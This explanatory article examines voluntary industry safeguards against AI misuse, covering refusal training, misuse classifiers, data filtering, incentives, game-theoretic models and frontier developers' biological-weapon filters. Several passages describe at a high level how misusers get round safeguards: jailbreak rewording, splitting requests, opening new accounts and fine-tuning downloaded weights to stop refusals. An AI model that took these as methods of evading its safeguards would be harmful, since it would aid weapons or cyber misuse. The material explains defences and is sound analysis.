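# Industry self-regulation against AI misuse: commercial incentives and the limits of voluntary safeguards

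## What self-regulation of AI misuse consists of

In industry self-regulation, companies write, apply and check their own rules, individually or as an industry, without being legally required to. In artificial intelligence, much of this concerns misuse, the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm. The companies are mostly frontier developers, the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer, and almost anyone can open an account. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most efforts to manage the risks of such models were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them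 legal requirements.

### What counts as misuse

The simplest way to distinguish misuse from other AI risks is to ask who, if anyone, intends harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses this test to separate four kinds of risk. In misuse, the user tells the system to do something harmful against the developer's intent, such as helping a hacker attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly acts against the developer's intent. In a mistake, nobody intends harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault.

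The distinction between misuse and mistakes has more to do with remedies than with blame. Engineers can make mistakes rare by testing, because nobody is trying to defeat the tests. People intent on misuse try to get around safeguards by rewording a refused question, breaking it into harmless-looking parts or opening a second account, so the developer has to keep repairing the safeguards.

The DeepMind definition, which treats misuse as whatever goes against the developer's intent, is awkward where companies set their own rules. A harmful use that the developer tolerates would not count as misuse, so a company could narrow what counts by relaxing its policy. The wider definition, any deliberate use of a model by a person to cause harm, avoids this.

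Biological misuse means using a model to help obtain, grow or alter a pathogen or toxin. A model can pull together scattered published work and help a novice work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Chemical misuse is the equivalent for toxic compounds, and evaluators have studied it less. Cyber misuse means using a model to find weaknesses in software, write code that exploits them, or carry out parts of a break-in.

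The evidence is much firmer for cyberattacks than for weapons. Attackers already use models, and Bengio and colleagues cite a developer's November 2025 report of an intruder who used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of a break-in. For biological weapons, researchers rely on estimates of *uplift*, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than without it. Laws and treaties stop them from testing this on actual weapons, so they usually measure uplift on harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Early studies found little or none. A later study, using a model without the relevant safeguards, found substantial uplift, but equipment and materials remain hard to obtain, and nobody knows how well the result applies to real weapons. Several developers nonetheless spent money on added protections for the models they released in 2025, saying they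 could not rule out the danger, although there was no record of injuries.

### The measures and what they cost

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. Developers can add one at almost any stage, from collecting training data to delivering output to the customer. The table draws mainly on Shah and colleagues and on an issue brief about biological misuse from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes most frontier developers.

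| Where the safeguard acts | What the developer does | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes dangerous material before the model learns from it | Useful knowledge, since vaccine research and weapons work share much of their biology |
| Refusals | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | False refusals (legitimate requests blocked by mistake) and constant retraining |
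| Misuse filters | Runs a separate program, often a classifier, that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones | Computing power, slower answers and more false refusals |
| User checks | Asks customers to prove who they are before they use certain abilities | Friction at sign-up, privacy complaints, customers who would rather stay anonymous |
| Account bans | Watches how each customer behaves over time and closes suspicious accounts | Staff time, and honest researchers whose work looks suspicious |
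| Staged release | Opens a new model to a small, vetted group first | Delayed sales |
| Protection of the model's parameters | Limits who can copy the trained numbers that make up the model | Security spending, and new tools so that its own researchers can work without direct access |

Refusals and filters look alike to a customer, but refusals are trained into the model, while filters run outside it. To train refusals, a developer shows the model examples of requests it should decline, then rewards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place, which is why a cleverly worded request (a "jailbreak") can still bring the ability out. Bengio and colleagues mention one public exercise that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks of this sort on leading models. With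 a misuse filter in place, a request that gets past the model's refusals must also get past the filter. Developers stack several such layers in the hope that they will not all fail on the same request.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data takes little computing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out biological-threat material by running a simple word list over the documents, then having a small classifier read only the ones it flagged. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computing as training the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, and filtered individual tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, instead of whole documents. Its largest models ended up about as weak at medicine as if they had been trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, and the paper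 describes the method as inexpensive at scale. The larger cost, shown in the table's first row, is commercial, because a developer that filters out virology has a poorer product to sell to a vaccine maker.

Filters have also become cheaper to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the newest filter for Anthropic's Claude models adds only 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation did. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the filter refused 0.05% of requests. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of false refusals should be lower still. That rate is an average, though, and a blocked request probably loses more goodwill among biologists, who encounter the filter often, than among people asking for recipes.

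Nobody publishes comparable figures for the customers lost to identity checks or the sales lost to a month's delay, though these may well be the larger sums. The Frontier Model Forum describes refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers as common practice, but lists identity checks among experimental or proposed techniques. Banks have checked identities for decades, so technical difficulty does not seem to fully explain the difference. Another explanation is that identity checks inconvenience every customer, while refusals and filters require nothing extra from ordinary ones. Some developers do vet users, as Bengio and colleagues note, so this is a tendency at most.

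Most of these safeguards also require the developer to keep the model on its own computers. Once a developer lets people download the parameters, it can no longer monitor accounts or run filters, and users can train the model to stop refusing requests.

### Three levels of promise

At the lowest level, self-regulation is one company's policy. Many frontier developers publish a *safety framework*, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These commitments are usually conditional. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will add specified safeguards before release. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Each company chooses its own tests and thresholds and can change them.

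An industry agreement binds several companies to one another, at least loosely. The main example in the West is the Frontier Model Forum, which works largely by pooling research and information. In China, 17 companies made joint pledges through a national industry alliance in December 2024. A more ambitious scheme emerged in September 2026, when OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that the companies were modelling it on the American regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms.

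Companies also make pledges to governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists half a dozen sets of voluntary rules of this kind, including the commitments that the White House secured in 2023 and those that developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The latest such pledge is an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A pledge to a government has no more legal force than a company's own policy, but breaking it will displease that government.

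The levels influence one another. In Seoul, 16 developers promised a group of governments that they would publish safety frameworks, and many of today's company policies exist because of that promise. Enforcement is much the same at every level. *Beyond Training* (2026), a classification of ways to govern AI systems in use, attributes it to reputation, contracts and the pressure companies put on each other.

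### Between self-regulation and law

Regulation ranges from pure self-regulation to ordinary law, in which the state writes and enforces the rules. Co-regulation lies between the two, with industry writing the detailed rules and the state approving or enforcing them. *Considerations on COM(2016)287*, EU Monitor's reproduction of the preamble to a European directive on broadcasting and video platforms, describes self-regulation as companies and associations adopting guidelines for themselves and being responsible for monitoring and enforcing them. Co-regulation adds a legal link to the state. A public authority recognises the scheme, audits it and helps to fund it, and the state can step in if the scheme misses its objectives.

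The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, is a working example. As Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, the industry pays for FINRA and helps govern it, but every brokerage must join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. FINRA can fine or expel members. Thomas writes that the Frontier Model Forum lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. A standards body that copied FINRA's rulebook without those features would still be self-regulation.

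Europe's AI Act also belongs near the middle of the scale, because it sets general requirements and leaves the details to technical standards and codes of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that industry plays a substantial part in shaping both, and that the Act relies on such instruments more than earlier European product law did. California has moved closer to ordinary law with an act that sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks, which began as voluntary documents.

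When outsiders check a company's work, it is less clear whether the scheme counts as self-regulation. *Beyond Training* excludes schemes with accredited laboratories or independent auditors, purely as a matter of definition. The choice is reasonable because a company that cannot assess its own work has given up much of what makes self-regulation attractive to it.

### The general arguments

People who favour self-regulation usually argue first that it is faster. A legislature may need years to pass a rule about a technology that changes within months, while a company can alter a filter the day after someone defeats it. They also argue that companies have more expertise. As Thomas points out, the details a regulator would need about training data, test results and what a model can do are either trade secrets or know-how held by employees whom governments struggle to hire. Self-regulation is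 also more flexible when the evidence is thin, because a company can drop a safeguard that turns out to be useless more easily than a parliament can repeal a law. These are good reasons to let companies help write the rules but weaker reasons to leave them unsupervised, and Thomas himself uses the first two, speed and expertise, to argue for a supervised body like FINRA.

The standard objections start with enforcement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses several AI governance systems against conditions for legitimate authority, rates developers' voluntary commitments as failing on four of six dimensions and strained on the other two. It rates the American drug regulator's arrangements for medical AI as failing on none. These ratings are judgements, but they rest on fairly plain facts. Developers report on themselves without outside verification and revise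 their commitments alone. They also have commercial reasons to keep test results private, which makes the problem worse. Bengio and colleagues found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

Self-regulation involves a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether a model is too dangerous to sell would also be the one selling it. The company also pays for safeguards, while much of the benefit goes to other people. *The Role of Legal Frameworks in Shaping Ethical Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) describes some critics' complaint that companies adopt voluntary rules to head off or weaken stricter ones.

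European experience with media codes suggests that a code's design affects how well it works. The general provisions of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive require a code to have clear objectives, regular and independent monitoring, and effective sanctions. The directive's preamble says that a "legislative backstop", the prospect of law if the code fails, was an important factor in getting companies to comply. By comparison, the AI safety frameworks of 2025 had objectives of varying clarity, no standard outside audit, and no sanction beyond embarrassment and lost goodwill. Whether that is enough depends on how much a company minds embarrassment and what it would have to give up to avoid it.

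The general arguments cannot settle this, since both sides describe tendencies. It is more informative to look at what particular companies did, what they stood to lose if someone misused their models, and what happened when a safeguard worked against their interests.

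## What a developer gains and loses by guarding against misuse

Economists call a cost that falls on people who neither make nor buy a product an *externality*, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing externalities. If a stranger uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. The developer bears some of it only if customers, courts, governments, employees or investors penalize it.

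In October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus for its first sale of shares, which gave an unusually full account of what it might have to pay. Risks take up about 30% of the text, according to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. He criticizes Anthropic for covering how AI could hurt its shareholders but not how its products could harm everyone else. That is a little unfair, because a prospectus exists to warn investors. But this focus makes the filing useful evidence of which harms the company thinks might also hurt its own business.

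### How harm to others becomes a cost to the developer

Companies that make dangerous products usually have three kinds of reason to make them safer: market forces, liability law, and regulation by government or industry. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that all three apply to AI companies, though more weakly than in older industries. Among market forces, pressure from customers differs from pressure from bad publicity, staff or investors.

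In the textbook account, customers who prefer safe products refuse to buy dangerous ones or pay less for them, and something like this happens in AI. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising its concern for safety. A bank that offers a model to its own customers has good reason to care what people can get the model to do. But as Askell and colleagues point out, buyers can judge a complex model no better than they can judge aviation software, and people who cannot tell safe models from unsafe ones will not pay extra for safe ones. The victim of misuse is also usually someone other than the buyer. A law firm that uses a model to summarise contracts loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model to hack a water company.

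Some customers want fewer restrictions. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a national security risk. By June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic is fighting the designation in court and has told investors that the dispute could deter other customers. Restricting a government's use of a model is different from refusing to help a novice make a toxin, but the commercial logic is similar, because a company that forbids a use gives up the customers who want it.

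Brand risk is the revenue, investment, staff or political goodwill that a company expects to lose if the public ties its product to harm. A company can face this risk even if its own customers never noticed anything wrong. But someone has to connect the harm to the product, and attackers seldom disclose which model they used. They may also have used several. Bengio and colleagues conclude that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

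Reputational damage can also spread from one company to others. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation. A careless developer therefore bears only part of the reputational damage it causes, while careful developers bear some they could not have prevented. Fear of embarrassment may also give developers a reason to keep quiet about risks. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic lists its own public statements about AI risks as something opponents might use against it in court. The scandal over sexualised images from xAI's Grok model offers some evidence of how much bad publicity influences a company in practice.

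Liability law works more directly, by making a company compensate the people it has harmed. If courts could do this perfectly, the externality would disappear, because the company would save a dollar for every dollar of harm it prevented. Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing law comes close to this for general-purpose AI. Victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. The developer also shares responsibility with whoever built an application on the model, whoever runs it, and the user. In a misuse case, the user has done something wrong, so the developer can easily blame them.

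Even if victims win a lawsuit, they cannot recover more than the company has, because its shareholders have limited liability and can lose only the value of their shares. Askell and colleagues remark in a footnote that if a company's ability to pay caps what a catastrophe would cost it, the company will probably give catastrophes too little weight. In other industries, insurance can cover damages that a company can't pay, and insurers sometimes require precautions in return. Anthropic, however, told investors that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to either.

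A company may also add safeguards so that legislators feel less need to require them. Anthropic's filing mentions "sweeping regulatory responses" as a possible result of an incident at any frontier developer. But if an incident at one company can lead to rules for all of them, one company's safeguards only slightly reduce the chance of new rules, and its rivals benefit without doing anything. Lobbying may be a cheaper way to reduce that chance. David Evan Harris, a former member of Meta's responsible AI team, told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had seen the industry work behind the scenes to weaken or kill bills he helped to draft in California (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). Governments may also hesitate to regulate because AI companies can move abroad fairly easily, and countries that see AI as strategically important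 may not want to slow their own developers while others press ahead.

Staff matter because research talent is scarce and some researchers care a good deal about the effects of their work. According to the website The State of AI, a researcher named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* recounts that he then resigned, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", and that the news spread well beyond the industry. A reputation for caution therefore helps a company recruit, and a company that loses that reputation may lose people publicly. Coxon's warning was about human survival rather than misuse in particular, so pressure from staff may not push a company towards better misuse filters. Pay also works against caution. Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Microsoft and Google, told the Senate committee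 that promotions and raises encourage employees to get products out.

Finally, anything that might wreck a company's later profits should lower what investors will pay for its shares today, which gives managers a reason to guard against events that have not happened yet. But investors also pay for growth, which is much easier to see. A few weeks after the Senate hearing, at which former insiders warned that soaring valuations would undermine safety promises, OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $157 billion, up from $86 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that in its prospectus, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the company presumably expected investors to dislike hearing about it.

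### What these incentives might be worth

An example helps show how much of a harm the company itself bears. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is considering two safeguards, one that makes a catastrophic attack less likely and one that prevents an embarrassing, widely reported scandal that most people would recover from.

| Invented figures | Catastrophic attack | Visible scandal |
|---|---|---|
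| Yearly chance without the safeguard | 0.1% | 50% |
| Yearly chance with it | 0.02% | 5% |
| Harm to the public | $1 trillion | $50 million |
| Chance that people blame the company | 30% | 100% |
| Company's loss if they do | $100 billion, all it has | $200 million |
| Value of the safeguard to the public, per year | $800 million | $22.5 million |
| Value of the safeguard to the company, per year | $24 million | $90 million |

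The first safeguard lowers the yearly chance of an attack by 0.08 percentage points. An attack would cost the public $1 trillion, so the public's expected gain is $800 million a year. The company's expected gain is $24 million a year, because it has a 30% chance of being blamed for an attack and would lose $100 billion if it were. The second safeguard lowers the chance of the scandal by 45 percentage points, which is worth $90 million to the company and $22.5 million to the public.

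If each safeguard costs $50 million a year, a company that cares only about profit will buy protection against the scandal but not the attack, even if it has accurate information and bears no one ill will. Its brand risk depends mainly on how visible the harm is and whether the company is blamed, and much less on how severe the harm is. Once the damage exceeds everything the company owns, more damage doesn't increase its losses, so an attack that did $10 trillion of harm would cost it no more than one that did $1 trillion.

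The gap between $800 million and $24 million has two causes, which need different remedies. The company might escape blame, and it can lose no more than it is worth. If investigators could always trace the attack to the right model, the safeguard would be worth $80 million to the company. If the chance of blame stayed at 30% but the company were worth $1 trillion, the safeguard would be worth $240 million. A valuation that high is no longer far-fetched. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) included Anthropic among three American companies that might go public in 2026 at more than $1 trillion. On this arithmetic, very large developers have more reason to fear a catastrophe than small ones do.

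A safeguard's cost matters as much as its value. Anthropic's filters against weapons requests raise the cost of running its models by about 5%, according to the brokerage Longport's summary of *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. For a hypothetical company that spends $10 billion a year on running its models, such a filter would cost $500 million. Society should want the filter if it achieves what the example assumes, but a company that expects to gain $24 million from it should not. If the 5% refers to Anthropic's older filters, the newer kind, which needs 3.5% as much computing, would cost about $17.5 million, and the company would buy it out of self-interest. Making a safeguard cheaper can therefore align a company's interests with society's without changing anybody's motives.

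A developer can only guess at these probabilities. Askell and colleagues warn that a developer that is overconfident about its system will underinvest even by its own standards.

### Why rivals may do less than they would all prefer

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer has no competitors. Caution takes time as well as money, and delay matters more if the first company to release a new kind of system can win customers who find it hard to switch, or secure scarce chips and researchers. Askell and colleagues describe how this could lead to a race to the bottom on safety. One company cuts its testing to move faster, and its rivals cut theirs because they expect to fall behind otherwise. The companies end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products.

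This is a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Such problems sometimes benefit the public, as when companies in a price war would all prefer to stop but their customers pay less. When companies compete by cutting back on safety, however, much of the harm falls on outsiders. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure among today's developers, who risk losing market share to less cautious rivals if they delay a release for more testing.

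Askell and colleagues note that speed is worth less when latecomers can do better than pioneers, as they sometimes do by copying the leader's research and learning from its mistakes. Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum standard. Microsoft seems to have wanted something similar for facial recognition in 2018, when it called for rules requiring every company to invest in reducing the risks. Askell and colleagues reason that without liability or regulation, safeguards against misuse of that technology may cost a company more than they bring in.

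Suppose two developers can each be careful or careless. Using invented numbers again, each makes a profit of 10 if both are careful and 5 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 2 and the other earns 12. Whatever the other does, a developer earns more by being careless (12 rather than 10 if the other is careful, 5 rather than 2 if the other is careless). Both therefore end up careless and earn 5, although each would have earned 10 if both had been careful.

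Now suppose that fines or lost contracts reduce the profit from being careless alone from 12 to 8. If a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it expects a profit of 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from being careful and 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*) from being careless. Being careful is more profitable when *p* is above 0.6, so the developer will then choose it even though nobody forces it to. If the profit from being careful alone also rises from 2 to 4, *p* only has to be above one-third.

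Askell and colleagues derive five factors that favour cooperation from a table of payoffs like this one. The last column gives illustrations for misuse.

| Factor | In the example | What might bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A higher *p* | Outside checks that a rival really runs its filters |
| Shared upside | More than 10 when both are careful | Businesses that buy more AI once they trust the industry |
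| Low exposure | More than 2 for being careful alone | Cheaper safeguards that lose fewer customers |
| Low advantage | Less than 12 for being careless alone | Fines, or customers who leave |
| Shared downside | Less than 5 when both are careless | A backlash that hits every developer |

Anthropic's remarks about industry-wide damage suggest that developers already feel the shared downside, but that alone may not be enough to make them careful. If mutual carelessness yields only 1 and the other original numbers stay the same, a developer that expects its rival to be careless will prefer to be careful, since it then gets 2 instead of 1. But if it expects its rival to be careful, it can still get 12 by being careless. More trust that the rival will be careful then makes the developer less careful, an exception that the paper acknowledges.

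Developers have tried to limit what they can lose by being careful alone. They use competitor clauses, which tie a developer's own safeguards to what its rivals do, but these clauses also mean that a careless rival can loosen everyone else's safeguards. Close competition makes the problem worse, because a small saving in time can then change who leads. The problem is easier to manage when companies deal with each other repeatedly, since they can reward good behaviour and retaliate against bad.

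### Safety spending along the supply chain

Many developers sell their models to other companies, which build them into products and face the public themselves. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses who pays for safety in that arrangement. One provider owns a model and several competing firms rent it. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. The provider and the firms make their choices in this order:

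1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices settle at the level where customers buy it all.

Everyone foresees the later steps, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last one.

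A firm's cost of producing one unit is *c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*, where *n* is the amount of safety training behind the firm's product, measured in examples collected. The cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model is *a*, while *b* sets the size of the penalty for imperfect training and *β* measures how quickly training reduces that penalty. If *β* is 0.5, four times as many examples halve the penalty, and sixteen times as many quarter it. Both the provider's training and the firm's own count towards *n*, but the provider's counts for less because it is less relevant to the firm's business.

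Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking sales from other agencies. Those captured sales are a gain for the agency but not for the industry, so a single owner of all the agencies would ignore them. Tsoy's formulas imply that five firms, with *β* equal to 1 and products halfway between unrelated and identical, would each reach about 1.5 times the safety level that maximises industry profit. That is still slightly less than the level that would be best for the industry and its consumers together. More competition doesn't always increase safety, however, because it also shrinks profits and with them the reward for reducing costs.

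In the main version of the model, the provider faces no liability or loss of reputation when something goes wrong, so it gains from safety only because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer AI model. One round of training by the provider helps every firm, which should make it good value, but the provider has to share the benefit with the firms when they negotiate fees. If it charges a flat subscription and has the same bargaining power as the firms, it keeps half the benefit. If it charges by the amount of text processed, it keeps less, because higher fees discourage use. The firms might all gain by jointly paying for more training, but each negotiates only its own fee, so the joint payment never happens. Tsoy says only that the provider "may" underinvest, because competition makes the firms value safety more, which strengthens the provider's incentive to invest.

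A minimum standard can help in this model. If the regulator applies it to the firms' finished products, a standard below what they already achieve changes nothing, while a higher one makes the firms do more and the provider do at least as much as before. If the regulator applies it to the provider's model instead, the firms may cut back their own training, but the total does not fall. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with only one firm, suggested that weak rules could backfire, but Tsoy does not find this. Strict rules, however, reduce profits and may lead firms to stop using the provider's model or drive the provider out of the market. These results assume perfect enforcement, which no regulator has.

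Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and deals only with lower-impact errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training increases. This exclusion matters a great deal for misuse. In the formula, *b* includes only harm that comes back to the firm through lost reputation or penalties, so fines raise it. It leaves out harm to a stranger who never deals with the firm and cannot tell which model the attacker used. Tsoy's model is therefore good evidence that companies competing for customers will guard against harms like the scandal in the invented example, but it gives no reason to expect them to guard against the attack.

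### Profit and other motives

The analysis above assumes that companies want only money, and some critics think this is close to the truth for frontier developers, whatever their charters say. Only companies with very large backers can raise enough capital to build the most capable models. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. A company with commitments that large has to keep growing. The critics argue that if its managers gave up much revenue for safety, investors and suppliers of computing power could take their money to a less scrupulous rival. The companies left at the frontier would be those that put profit first, and they would keep their internal rules only while doing so cost them little.

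Former insiders at these companies lend the argument some support. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate that her time there had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". William Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI, said he resigned after the company cut back his team and he lost faith that it would make responsible decisions. Harris said that the teams he had worked on at Meta no longer existed. People who leave a company are more likely to be unhappy with it than people who stay, but these witnesses had seen decisions that outsiders had not.

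The people who run companies have motives besides profit. Askell and colleagues call a company driven only by profit an implausible abstraction, and use it as a kind of worst case. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can help make this true.

Some founders have tried to protect their non-commercial motives by law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Ordinary shareholders would therefore find it hard to force the company to drop a costly safeguard. By Mowshowitz's reading, though, the founders and employees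 together can overrule the trust. The structure protects the founders' judgement from market pressure, but the public still depends on that judgement being good.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that the company will sometimes give up revenue for a principle. But refusing the military may also have pleased other customers and the company's own staff, so principle may not have been its only motive.

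Good motives do not always favour caution, either. Askell and colleagues point out that a developer might release a system it considers worse than no system at all, if it believes a rival would otherwise release something even worse. Two well-meaning companies that distrust each other could race as hard as two greedy ones. Motives are also hard to observe, since both kinds of company would adopt a safeguard that pleases customers. A company reveals more about its motives when it spends heavily, over a long period, to prevent a harm that few people would ever have traced to it.

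## Filters against biological and chemical weapons

In the spring of 2025, no American law required AI developers to block requests for help with biological weapons, and no attack had pressured them to do so. Three of the largest developers still added protections within about ten weeks of one another, and each admitted that it did not know whether its model was dangerous enough to need them. This is the strongest evidence for the view that developers will adopt safeguards voluntarily.

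### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic acted first, on 22 May 2025, according to Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). The company's safety framework ranks protections by "AI Safety Level". Its earlier models all ran at level 2, where the main defence against weapons requests was training the model to refuse them. Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, was the first to run at level 3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists the added protections, including misuse filters, rewards for people who report ways around them, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's parameters. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, so that stealing a file as large as a frontier model would take a long time.

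The framework calls for level 3 when a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial described in Anthropic's technical report on the Claude 4 models. Groups of eight to ten people, recruited through outside contractors, had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a list of required steps. People without Claude scored 25% on average and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it, was 1.70.

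Anthropic had judged that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was just inside the acceptable range. Every participant also ran into critical failures. But the groups were small, and both scores had margins of 13 percentage points either way. At the extremes, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so the result is weak evidence that the true figure is below 2.8.

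The other tests gave mixed results. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and thought it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. It scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of danger, and 0.72 on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than an older Claude model and short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

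Anthropic's framework had already settled what to do in such a case. It requires the higher level unless the company can show that a model is well below the threshold, so doubt counts in favour of protection. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also gives two practical reasons for acting early. The company wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected the first version to have faults that only real use would expose. It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. By early 2026 it was less tentative. It launched a later model, Opus 4.6, at level 3 because of what the model had demonstrably been able to do, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

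Chemical weapons received less attention. The filters on Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own, relying instead on analysis by British and American government institutes. It already had the technology, since its researchers had built and tested a chemical filter months before. Anthropic said it put biological risks first because their largest consequences, such as pandemics, are worse.

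### OpenAI, Google and other developers

In June 2025, OpenAI predicted in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its coming models would reach the level it calls High, meaning they could meaningfully help a novice create a biological or chemical threat. It wrote that "we don't think it's acceptable to wait and see" whether an attack happens. In July it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out multistep tasks, and treated it as High. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice this kind of help.

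OpenAI's technical report *ChatGPT Agent* explains that the company made the decision because small improvements add up. Each new model had looked only slightly better at biology than the last, so a company that waited for a clear jump might cross the threshold without noticing. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it might cut days of research to minutes for people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

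Google followed on 1 August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) states that the model had set off an early warning for weapons-related knowledge, and that the company needed more study to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold itself. Google added safeguards in the meantime. In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that Deep Think had not crossed the threshold. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the early warning, but Google had by then redefined its threshold in terms of expected real-world harm, so the two models faced different tests. Google still kept safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro. This is better evidence of voluntary effort than its decision to add safeguards to Deep Think, because the company's own rules no longer seemed to require them.

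By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were the clearest examples of developers with dedicated biological filters. Google's documents refer more loosely to "safety filtering" and "system-level interventions", and ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary, indicates that protections remained active for that model in 2026. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes measures to refuse requests about weapons and to stop users from bypassing its safeguards, but does not make clear whether these include a separate filter. According to the Frontier Model Forum, only some of its members' safety frameworks mention custom-trained filters.

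### From written rules to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), published four months before the launch of Opus 4, describes the method Anthropic's researchers used. They start with a list of rules in plain English, called a constitution, that names both permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, the chemical version forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. The permitted list matters commercially because without it the filter would learn to block anything that sounded like chemistry.

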